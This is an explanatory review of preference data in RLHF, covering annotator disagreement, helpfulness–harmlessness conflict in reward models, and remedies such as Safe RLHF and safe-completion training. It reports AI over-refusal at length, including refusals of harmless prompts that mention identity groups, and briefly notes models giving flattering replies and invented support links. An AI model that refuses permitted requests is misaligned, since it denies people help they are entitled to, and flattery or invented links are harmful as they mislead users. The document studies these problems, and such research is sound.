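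If 39% of the labels had been flipped at random, no model could score above 61% on held-out pairs, except by luck. Anthropic's 2022 reward model scored higher than that on three sets of helpfulness comparisons. It predicted 74% of choices between responses from the base model, 70% when a reward model had preselected the responses, and 67% when the responses came from models already trained with RLHF. Random flips can therefore affect at most 26%, 30% and 33% of the labels in these sets. A 2026 model from Song and colleagues reached about 68% on a test set covering both halves of HH-RLHF.

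Even these limits are probably too generous, because some pairs are close calls. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores 1 point higher is preferred only 73% of the time, so a model with the exact scores would still get 27% of such pairs wrong. Close calls also explain the fall from 74% to 67% better than carelessness does, because the two responses in a pair became harder to tell apart as the models improved.

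Cleanlab checked 321,600 labels, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so Pan and colleagues seem to have split each pair and labelled the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. Their own method also treats responses one at a time. But splitting the pairs removes the comparison. A classifier that sees only the answer that the Berlin Wall fell in 1988, without the worse answer it beat, is likely to label it bad, and Cleanlab would then flag a sensible choice as noise.

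The datasets fit this explanation. The three with low estimates recorded something about each response on its own, while the two with high estimates recorded only which of two responses did better. The 47.8% for Stanford Human Preferences is close to the rate at which a classifier guessing at random would disagree with the labels. The 39% for HH-RLHF probably reflects overlap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses more than mistakes by workers.

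However, held-out accuracy only limits how many errors there can be of the kind a model can't predict. If workers consistently preferred responses with dead links, a reward model would learn that preference and score well against their labels. Cleanlab has the same weakness, since its classifier also learns from those labels. HH-RLHF could contain many predictable mistakes that neither method would find.

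### Disagreement that is not error

Annotators could agree with one another 63% of the time either because their tastes differ or because they make mistakes. A retest could distinguish the two. If their tastes are firm but different, each person would make the same choice nearly every time. If they share the same preferences but choose wrongly in 25% of pairs, each person would repeat only about 63% of their choices. More labels would help with mistakes, but with firm differences in taste they would only measure the size of the majority more precisely.

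In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected new judgements of HH-RLHF that help show which group the dataset's original annotators resemble. They recruited 32 professional annotators and took 700 conversations from each half of the dataset. For each half, 21 annotators judged 100 conversations each, so three people judged every conversation. Ten of the annotators worked on both halves. Annotators could prefer either response or choose "neutral", which the researchers presented as an equally valid answer. Afterwards, they watched a replay of their session and explained each decision aloud.

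| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral choices | 43.9% | 31.1% |
| Choices that departed from the majority | 20.2% | 23.3% |
| Average time to choose | 56 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Average time to explain the choice | 309 seconds | 275 seconds |

Annotators saw no difference in harm in almost half of their harmlessness judgements, even though Anthropic had already dropped every comparison in which the original worker expressed only the weakest preference. Those workers had written the prompts themselves and were trying to provoke harm, so they may have noticed differences that a later reader missed. But many pairs also contain two harmless responses or two equally bad ones, which gives a worker who has to pick one little reason to prefer either. If annotators had to choose in every pair and picked at random whenever they would have said "neutral", a perfect predictor would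 score only 78% on harmlessness and 84% on helpfulness, even if no one made a mistake.

The annotators disagreed often, even though the rates of departure from the majority sound low. With three annotators, a majority is either unanimous or two against one, so a departure rate of 20.2% means that about 61% of the harmlessness conversations with a majority had a dissenter. The figure for helpfulness is about 70%. These rates also leave out conversations where all three annotators gave different answers. Annotators answering at random in the same overall proportions would have departed from the majority about 28% of the time for harmlessness and 29% for helpfulness, so the real agreement was not much better than chance.

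The annotators took about the same time to choose on both tasks but longer to explain their choices about harm. When He and colleagues asked four language models to judge the same conversations, the models chose "neutral" less often than people did, at most 4% of the time. A developer who replaces annotators with a language model will get a preference for many pairs where people have none.

He and colleagues also tested whether the differences between annotators were personal. They gave a language model up to eight of one annotator's past choices and asked it to predict that person's other choices. As a control, they gave it another annotator's past choices. On harmlessness, the model was 47.7% accurate with the person's own choices and 45.0% with someone else's. On helpfulness, the figures were 51.5% and 47.1%. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%.

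Annotators therefore have habits that carry over between conversations, and these seem to matter a little more for helpfulness. Adding the spoken reasons to the examples raised average accuracy on helpfulness from 50.1% to 53.7%. The gain on harmlessness, from 48.9% to 50.5%, could be chance. The difference may be because people can describe what they look for in a helpful answer more easily than what makes one answer less harmful, although reasons given afterwards may partly be rationalisations.

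The effects are modest, and the predictions were not reliably better than always guessing the annotator's most common answer. One of the personal habits may be how readily someone chooses "neutral". Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who chose it often for harmlessness also tended to do so for helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.73. With only ten people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Because He and colleagues didn't retest anyone, their results can't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from slips.

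Community Alignment has clearer evidence of stable differences between annotators. Movva and colleagues estimated how strongly each annotator reacted to each feature, assuming that reactions to a feature follow a bell curve. A wide curve means that people differ by more than chance would produce in a limited number of choices. The curve for prose instead of lists was almost twice as wide as the next widest. The average annotator clearly prefers lists, but an estimated 18% prefer prose.

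These people's choices reflect their tastes rather than mistakes. When the researchers learned a person's taste for prose or lists from 16 of that person's conversations, they could predict the person's other choices slightly better, raising the AUC by about one percentage point. Random mistakes would not help predict other choices. The improvement is small partly because formatting is only one of many things that affect a choice.

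Annotators can disagree consistently because they interpret the question differently, rather than because their tastes differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could make the same choices on a retest while answering a different question from the others. Clearer instructions would bring their choices closer together, but would not change differences in taste, such as a preference for prose over lists.

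None of this is visible in a dataset that doesn't identify its annotators. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would learn to score lists higher and treat the choices of the 18% who prefer prose as wrong labels. An audit that looks for contradictions between similar records could flag the same choices as errors, even if the people who made them would choose the same way every time.

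## What training on both kinds of choice does to a model

The same refusal should get a low score after the question about the wool jumper and a high score after the question about the neighbour's email. A model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF can get both right only by identifying the kind of request from the prompt, and many training problems arise at that step.

### The conflict inside reward models

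Bai and colleagues measured the conflict by training reward models on 11 mixtures of the two kinds of comparison, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each. Models trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. A reward model that had learned nothing about harm would score the less harmful response higher half the time. One that has learned to reward compliance usually scores the response that complies higher, and in a red-teaming conversation that response is usually the more harmful one.

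Mixing in some of the other kind of data largely fixed this. Bai and colleagues suggest that the mixed models learned to recognise the kind of conversation and score the response accordingly. Larger models did this better, and their accuracy depended less on the exact proportions of the two kinds of data. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Training large models to judge summaries as well did not reduce their accuracy, so the difficulty isn't simply that one model is trained on several tasks.

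Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked at the same conflict in more detail. At the University of Copenhagen, they trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF: six language models, each trained on the helpfulness half, the harmlessness half or both, with three random starting points. The largest had 1.7 billion parameters. They then tested the reward models on public benchmarks in which one response is known to be better. These are some of the average accuracies:

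| The model should prefer | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong model's answer over a weak model's (easy pairs) | 87% | 18% | 88% |
| An answer over a refusal, for safe prompts with alarming words | 91% | 6% | 64% |
| A refusal, for similar prompts that are unsafe | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| A refusal of a dangerous request | 0.2% | 96% | 42% |
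| An answer that follows the instruction over one that only looks helpful | 23% | 74% | 21% |

The 18% comes from easy pairs, each with one answer from GPT-4 Turbo and one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. The requests were ordinary, with nothing to refuse, yet the harmlessness models scored Alpaca's answer higher about four times out of five. The 6% comes from XSTest, which includes harmless questions that contain words like "kill", such as how to kill a frozen computer program. On these, the harmlessness models nearly always scored the refusal higher.

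Tanwar and Atanasova read the last row as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against misleading answers. The result could also come from a model that simply prefers whichever response looks less helpful. Such a model would fail the easy pairs and pass the ones built to mislead a model that relies on surface features. The two specialists' accuracies add up to roughly 100% in most rows of the table, as one would expect if they had learned nearly opposite preferences.

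The mixed models were trained on all the data that the specialists had seen, but they failed many test items that the specialists got right. Of the items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models also got 57% right on the helpfulness tests and 62% on the harmlessness tests. This share was highest for simple behaviour, at 96% on one set of ordinary instructions and 87% on refusals of offensive requests. It was as low as 24% on the tests with misleading answers.

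These figures exaggerate the loss somewhat. When two specialists give opposite answers, one of them is right about almost every pair, so the measure compares the mixed model with a nearly perfect score. The table is a fairer guide, and it shows that mixing did no harm on the easy pairs but cut accuracy on dangerous requests from 96% to 42%. The mixed models' scores for good and bad responses were also closer together, much as Anthropic's mixed model had been slightly under-confident.

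### Shared neurons

To find out why the two objectives interfere, Tanwar and Atanasova looked at neurons, the units inside a network that each produce a number in response to the text. For each model trained on one objective, they selected the 10% of neurons most active on that objective's data. Setting these neurons to zero in a harmlessness model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Doing the same in a helpfulness model lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5.

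The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers. In the mixed models, switching off the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons that belonged to only one objective lowered them by about a point or less.

The two objectives could share neurons without conflict if both need the same information, such as what the user is asking about. To test for conflict, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity into the mixed model, once from the helpfulness specialist and once from the harmlessness specialist. They scored each test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on the harmlessness tests, which is decent evidence of conflict, although the method is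 fairly noisy, since two sets of random neurons scored +0.38 and 0 on the same tests. On the helpfulness tests the average was −0.04, which is almost no evidence of conflict.

### What the small models cannot settle

Anthropic's finding that size helps holds for only one of the two model families in the Copenhagen study. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, mixing the two kinds of choice lowered the accuracy of the SmolLM2 models by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. In the older GPT-2 family, the largest model lost about 6 points, more than either of the smaller ones. The SmolLM2 results alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the conflict disappears in any model of a useful size.

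The benchmark results make that less certain. As the mixed SmolLM2 models increased in size, the share of dangerous requests on which they preferred a refusal rose from 15% to 36% and then 69%. But their accuracy on safe prompts with alarming words barely changed, from 66% to 67% and then 68%.

Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model may do better on prompts such as a question about killing a computer program, which uses the vocabulary of the harmlessness data with the intent of the helpfulness data. Its accuracy on HH-RLHF isn't evidence that it does, because the two halves of the dataset share few topics and the subject alone usually indicates which standard applies. Tanwar and Atanasova kept their models small so they could retrain every parameter, and they leave larger models to future work.

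### Why assistants learn to refuse too much

A reward model's mistakes matter because an assistant is then trained to earn high scores from it. Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. These assistants would advise users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help.

The scores showed that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. The assistant's replies to red-teaming prompts scored about as high as the very best responses in the comparison data, while its replies to helpfulness prompts scored within the ordinary range, with plenty of room to improve.

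This is partly because a stock refusal is easy to learn and probably earned a very good score on red-teaming prompts, so a better refusal would have raised the score only a little.

Asking workers to pick the more harmful response made this worse, because their choices gave the reward model little evidence about which of two refusals was better. Bai and colleagues planned to have workers choose the best response in future.

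A little arithmetic shows how an easy score on harmful prompts can spoil the replies to harmless ones. Suppose that refusing scores 6 points more than answering when a prompt is harmful and 2 points less when it is harmless. The assistant meets a group of sensitive prompts that it can't tell apart. If a share p of them are harmful, refusing them all pays when

6p > 2(1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 25%. If 30% of the prompts are harmful, the assistant gains by refusing everyone, including the 70% who asked for something innocent.

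### Changing the mixture

By the same calculation, answering becomes the better policy if enough harmless prompts are added to the group that fewer than a quarter are harmful. Anthropic did roughly this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which Bai and colleagues say partly solved the problem. Their finished assistants were very helpful, and much harder to provoke than assistants trained on helpfulness alone.

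Changing the proportions moves the point at which the assistant starts refusing, though, and can't help it tell the prompts apart. The harmful 20% of a group may now get an answer along with the rest. A better remedy would make the two kinds of prompt easier to distinguish, or give the assistant a more useful option than answering or refusing.

### Over-refusal and identity terms

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Chehbouni and colleagues tested how much over-refusal HH-RLHF causes by training three older models on it. These models had received no extensive safety training, so any new tendency to refuse could be attributed to the dataset. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then used DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

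They did this with the helpfulness half, with the full dataset, and with a filtered version that left out every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". Then they gave the models XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts:

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 0.1% |
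| GPT-2 large | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

All three models learned to refuse from the harmlessness half of the data, but they did not distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones very well. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused a third of the safe prompts and complied with nearly 40% of the unsafe ones.

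The auditors counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the count includes the many replies in which the model apologised for not understanding. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's replies after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness half. As the composition of the chosen harmless responses would suggest, some of the apparent caution comes from the model learning to say it doesn't understand, though either kind of reply usually leaves an innocent question unanswered.

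Refusal rates also differed between groups. The auditors took 50 of XSTest's prompts about discrimination and substituted each of the 50 identity terms, changing nothing else, to make 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those with the word "Hispanic", but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

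Word counts in the training data may explain this. "Young", "old" and "American" appear more often in HH-RLHF's helpfulness conversations, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" more often in the red-teaming ones, where workers were trying to provoke abuse. A model can lower its loss by treating a group's name as a sign of danger. The filtered dataset lacked that association, and GPT-2 trained on it refused fewer safe prompts for almost every term.

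However, filtering didn't clearly improve the models' judgement. On XSTest, it lowered GPT-2's refusals of unsafe prompts by 12 points and of safe prompts by about 11, so the model mostly became less likely to refuse any prompt. Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts after filtering. The filtered version works reasonably well as a test of the hypothesis about identity terms, which is how Chehbouni and colleagues present it. They say explicitly that they aren't offering it as a better dataset.

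### How harmless requests come to look harmful

Newer papers trace the resemblance between harmless and harmful prompts to different stages of training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) argues that even before safety training, a base model represents prompts that merely sound toxic much like ones that are, so teaching it to refuse the toxic ones changes its replies to both. The paper proposes an extra stage before safety training that makes the model represent the two kinds of prompt more differently. In its experiments, this reduced over-refusal without loss of safety or general ability, though the conclusion acknowledges that the models were small.

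*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the parts of harmful safety-training prompts that seem to trigger refusals. It finds that models are more likely to reject a harmless question the closer it is in meaning to one of these triggers. The identity terms in HH-RLHF behave somewhat like these triggers. The two accounts fit together, since a trigger would cause fewer mistaken refusals if the model could already tell its harmless uses from its harmful ones. However, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing remedies still give little insight into why models trained on correct labels refuse harmless requests.

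Developers often describe over-refusal as a trade-off for safety. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's paper and found that half mention such a trade-off. They argue that this confuses two kinds of request. A model asked for instructions for a murder must choose between helpfulness and harmlessness, but refusing a harmless question about African Americans protects nobody. If the researchers are right, better training should be able to improve both qualities at once, at least on harmless questions.

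### Two reward models

For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety instead of using one for both. Meta reasoned that a single model would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as evaluate the responses.

About half of the helpfulness model's training data came from other sources, including the safety comparisons, and 10% of the safety model's data was helpfulness comparisons. This may be why neither model fell below chance on the other's test. The safety model predicted 64.5% of Meta's safety choices and 56.2% of its helpfulness choices. The helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of the helpfulness choices and 62.8% of the safety choices, so it was less than two points behind the safety model on safety. The gap was wider on safety pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better", where the safety model scored 94% and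 the helpfulness model 90%.

Two scores still have to become one reward. *Llama 2* uses a simple rule:

- If the prompt is tagged as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the response's safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

Sound advice on the wool jumper passes the safety check, so its reward is its helpfulness score. If advice on guessing security questions has a safety score of 0.10, its reward is 0.10, however useful it is. The threshold is conservative about overriding helpfulness. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses. The tags on prompts are meant to catch more of them.

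The tags also have a drawback. Tagged prompts ignore the helpfulness score, so a thoughtful refusal earns a higher reward than a curt one only if the safety model scores it higher. The 10% of helpfulness data in the safety model's training mix may help a little, since Meta found it especially useful for ranking pairs in which both responses were safe.

Meta also tested how the amount of safety data affects a model. It used the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples each time and varied the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000. With more safety data, safety scores rose markedly and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but false refusals became more common with every increase. They remained very rare on ordinary requests, at about 0.05%, but were much more frequent on 210 prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which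 is a sweet. A problem that appears only on unusual requests hardly changes an average over ordinary ones.

### A limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm within a limit, whereas Meta's rule switches between the scores. Annotators compared the same pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then trained a reward model R on the helpfulness choices and a cost model C on the harmlessness choices, with a higher cost for more harmful responses.

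A limit needs a fixed zero, but preference pairs give only the differences between scores. The researchers set the zero using annotators' labels of each response as safe or unsafe. In effect, training the cost model also involves comparing each response with an imaginary one that is exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Harmful responses should then have costs above 0 and harmless ones below 0.

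The goal of training is

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

where d is a safety margin that the developer chooses. To train toward this goal, the researchers turn the limit into a penalty:

maximise average R − λ × (average C + d)

The weight λ is never negative, and it changes during training. When the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and training penalizes harm more heavily. When the average cost is well below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

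Here are invented scores for three replies to the email request, with d set to 0 and the penalty for drifting from the starting model left out:

| Reply | R | C | R − λC, λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on guessing the security questions | 3 | 2 | **2** | 1 | −7 |
| Declines, but suggests how to settle things with the neighbour | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.75 | **2** | 4 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | **5** |

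The constructive reply scores highest only when the weight λ is between 0.6 and 3. If λ is lower, the hacking advice scores highest. If it is higher, the bare refusal does, because being rated slightly less harmful outweighs everything useful in the constructive reply. This is a small example of over-optimization for harmlessness. A developer who has to fix λ in advance doesn't know where the right range lies.

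Dai and colleagues compared their adjustable weight with seven fixed ones. Fixed weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than the adjustable weight.

They also ran three rounds of training on Alpaca 7B, adding new red-teaming prompts from the second round onward. On a set of mostly risky prompts, annotators judged 53.1% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. In head-to-head comparisons judged by people, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. By the usual conversion, it would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Alpaca was an easy model to improve, and some of the gains came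 from the new prompts and data. These results also don't measure how often the final model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Because the limit applies to the average cost, a model can meet it and still give some harmful replies. With the scores in the table, it could give the hacking advice in one reply out of five and the constructive reply in the other four. The average cost would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0, which is allowed, and the average reward would be 1.8, higher than the 1.5 for always being constructive. A margin of d = 0.5 prevents this in the example. In practice the average also covers different prompts, so very safe replies to one user can offset a harmful reply to another.

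Researchers have since tried to tighten the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the finished model meets the limit, and replaces the constraint on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, and another that uses a version of DPO to similar effect. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as it generates text. However, a stricter limit can't correct a faulty cost model. If the cost model has learned to treat a group's name as a sign of harm, a stricter limit will enforce that mistake more strictly.

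### Rewarding safe partial answers

The constructive reply in the table is neither the most helpful nor the least harmful, so it loses when the weight is wrong. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method for training models to give replies of this kind. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.

They object that ordinary refusal training depends on guessing what the user intends. They asked OpenAI's earlier model o3, in two different wordings, how to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request sounded like an engineering exercise and refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious. Since both wordings requested exactly the same figures, at least one of those replies must be wrong.

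Safe-completion training judges the response instead. The model first learns from examples to choose among a full answer, a general answer that leaves out risky detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses a product of two scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is the response's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. Safety measures how well the response follows OpenAI's written policy, and helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a useful alternative. Hacking advice with a safety of 0 gets a reward of 0, even if its helpfulness is 0.9 or higher. A bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a safety of 1 gets 0.1, while a refusal that also helps with the quarrel between the neighbours might get 0.5. If the reward subtracted a penalty for harm instead of multiplying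 the scores, enough helpfulness could make up for any amount of harm.

But a response with only a mild violation, with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.6, scores 0.54, slightly more than the careful refusal.

Along with the reward, OpenAI changed its policy from judging whether the user is asking for advice on wrongdoing to judging whether the response would make wrongdoing materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. But if the user states an intention to do harm, it should politely refuse to give even general information.

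Yuan and colleagues compared two models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The models differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Among responses graded safe, its responses were also more helpful than the other model's, by more than a point on a four-point scale when the request was malicious.

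The scale explains part of that large gain. It gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with some safety advice 2, so a model can gain a point by adding a paragraph of advice. The gains were small on harmless and ambiguous requests, where over-refusal is harmful.

Human reviewers supply better evidence. They compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

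| Comparison | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe completions, otherwise identical | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness judgements were ties. GPT-5 and o3 differ in much besides safety training, so the upper pair is the cleaner test. Helpfulness rose a good deal in that pair and safety didn't fall, which supports the auditors' view that some of the loss of helpfulness attributed to safety comes from how developers train for it.

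The safe-completion models' unsafe responses were less severe. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, in the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model broke the rules slightly more often than its counterpart on malicious requests about illicit activity, probably in minor ways. Rewarding borderline responses could produce both results, since a model that offers something useful has more chances to say slightly too much.

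The partial answers also differ from the ones participants in the earlier refusal experiment liked best, which were vague and didn't indicate that anything was missing. When asked about the pyrotechnic charge, GPT-5 stated what it wouldn't provide, then pointed to the safety standards and the manufacturer's data. Users may like this less than a reply that hides the omission, but it gives them a reason to look elsewhere for the missing information.

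*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives as the model writes them, without changing when it refuses. This should make refusals more pleasant, but a model that refuses harmless questions will still refuse them.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) targets the decision whether to refuse, in models that reason before they reply. It rewards the model for exploring a potentially harmful line of thought when that is useful, and separately for ending with a safe answer. When asked about killing a program, such a model can consider the harmful interpretation long enough to see that it doesn't apply. The resulting model has only 1.5 billion parameters, but it refused fewer ambiguous prompts than any of the wide range of models it was compared with, and it was no less safe. However, the method deliberately trains a model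 to think through harmful plans, so its safety depends on the model reliably abandoning them before it answers.

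## Changing the data before training

Developers can fix some problems in preference data before training. Changing existing labels is the cheapest repair. Removing or rebalancing pairs takes more work, and collecting new comparisons costs much more. A language model can also replace the human annotators at a low cost per label, but the labels then reflect the model's judgement rather than people's.

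### Flipping labels

Arena's voters usually preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and a reward model trained on their votes learns the same preference. Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature their autoencoder had found to rank pairs by how strongly they showed this preference. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the top 1,000 pairs and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the result.

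The reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original votes had learned to prefer unsafe responses. Scores for other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

That is a large effect for 1,000 flips, since the two Arena releases in the study contain about 240,000 votes before filtering. The flips probably worked so well because they all shifted the behaviour the test measures in the same direction. Even so, the repaired model got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

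The researchers themselves judged these votes to be wrong. Their method assumes that when the refusal feature is strong, the request deserved refusal and the refusal was the better response. Even the strongest examples include the horror story about a plane-crash survivor, which many people would consider harmless fiction. Unnecessary refusals are probably more common further down the ranking, and flipping the labels on those pairs would teach a model to over-refuse. A developer should therefore read pairs at several points in the ranking before choosing a cutoff, and keep the original votes, because a flipped label no longer records the voter's choice.

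The same flips change Arena's leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. These changes correct the leaderboard if it is meant to measure good behaviour, but they make it less accurate as a measure of what visitors like.

HH-RLHF's suspected errors are more scattered. Song and colleagues, who had searched it for contradictory labels, trained a 9-billion-parameter model with DPO on four versions of the data:

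| Training data | Accuracy on the original test labels | Accuracy on repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.45% | 69.18% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% |
| All suspicious pairs deleted, with no judge | 68.79% | 69.71% |
| 2,890 labels flipped and 974 pairs deleted | 68.96% | 69.77% |

The best repair raised accuracy by half a percentage point, or about 44 more correct predictions out of 8,535, and each version had only one full training run. Shorter runs with five random seeds provide some support for the gain. On test pairs whose labels the AI judge had reversed, every model trained on repaired data beat every model trained on unchanged data.

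Deleting every suspicious pair worked nearly as well as using Gemini to identify wrong labels, although it discarded 4,969 pairs that Gemini had classified as sound. Deletion is attractive when judges disagree, as they often did on this dataset. But it can remove rare topics, because an unusual prompt has no similar prompts to support its label. Song and colleagues therefore protected the 1.5% of prompts most unlike the others.

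### Balancing a feature

A reward model could learn the wrong lesson even from correct labels. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed sustainability won only about 33% of the time. One user asked for help building a first website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. From such pairs, a reward model could learn to penalize responses that stress sustainability in every context, even when a user asks how to cut a home's energy use.

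Irrelevance may not explain all of the penalty. Another losing response gave environmental concerns as a reason for the growth of remote work, which does answer the question. Movva and colleagues also found that reactions to sustainability varied significantly with annotators' politics and country, so some annotators may have disliked the subject.

Suppose that 1,000 pairs contain exactly one response that stresses sustainability, and that it loses 670 of them. A developer could even up the record in several ways:

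- Delete 340 of the losses, which leaves 330 wins and 330 losses.
- Keep every pair but give each loss a weight of 330/670, or about 0.49.
- Add 340 pairs in which the response about sustainability deserves to win.

Annotators were right to reject irrelevant sustainability advice. Deleting those comparisons or reducing their weight would make the reward model neutral about sustainability, but would also leave it with less evidence that relevance matters. Adding pairs about energy bills or recycling keeps that evidence and teaches the model when sustainability advice is welcome. Movva and colleagues similarly recommend sampling responses that protect against the unwanted association.

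Another method, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), adds artificial ties to the training data. For example, a developer could take two answers about building a website, one of which recommends green hosting, attach both to a question about baking bread, and label the pair a tie because neither answers the question. Training on the pair pulls the two scores together. With enough such pairs, the reward model should learn that a feature shouldn't affect the score when the answer is irrelevant to the question.

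Responses with lists have the opposite problem, since they can be preferred for their appearance. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite rejected responses to contain more of an overrated feature, such as list formatting or jargon. They kept the original labels, so the response with more of the feature was always the rejected one. They added ordinary Arena pairs to keep the training data from becoming too unusual, then trained existing reward models further. The models' excess preference shrank for all five features tested, most for jargon and vagueness.

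*RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a check to this method because a rewrite can accidentally improve a bad answer. A language model compares the rewritten response with the chosen one, and the pair is kept only if the chosen one is still better in substance and free of the unwanted feature. This left between 528 and 811 pairs for each of three reward models. The check is less reliable if the language model shares the reward model's bias toward lists, which it may.

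### Predicting what the data will teach

A developer would ideally find such problems before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, do this with features from inside the language model itself. They group prompts by kind, then measure how much more of a feature the chosen responses have than the rejected ones:

signal = (chosen − rejected, averaged over this kind of prompt) − (chosen − rejected, averaged over all other prompts)

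This separates sensible safeguards, such as refusing questions about burglary more often, from over-refusal, such as refusing questions about laundry more often.

The researchers tested their predictions on Dolci, an open dataset for training assistants. They predicted which features would become more common, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the preference pairs with DPO, and compared its responses before and after. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. For particular kinds of prompt, they explained 58%, which is still useful given that many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data.

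In the analysis, some pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. After training on Dolci, the model refused fewer harmful requests but also fewer harmless ones, so it seems to have become more compliant in general. Smaller groups of pairs rewarded flattering replies to speculative physics, or replies with links to support services. Those links were almost always invented.

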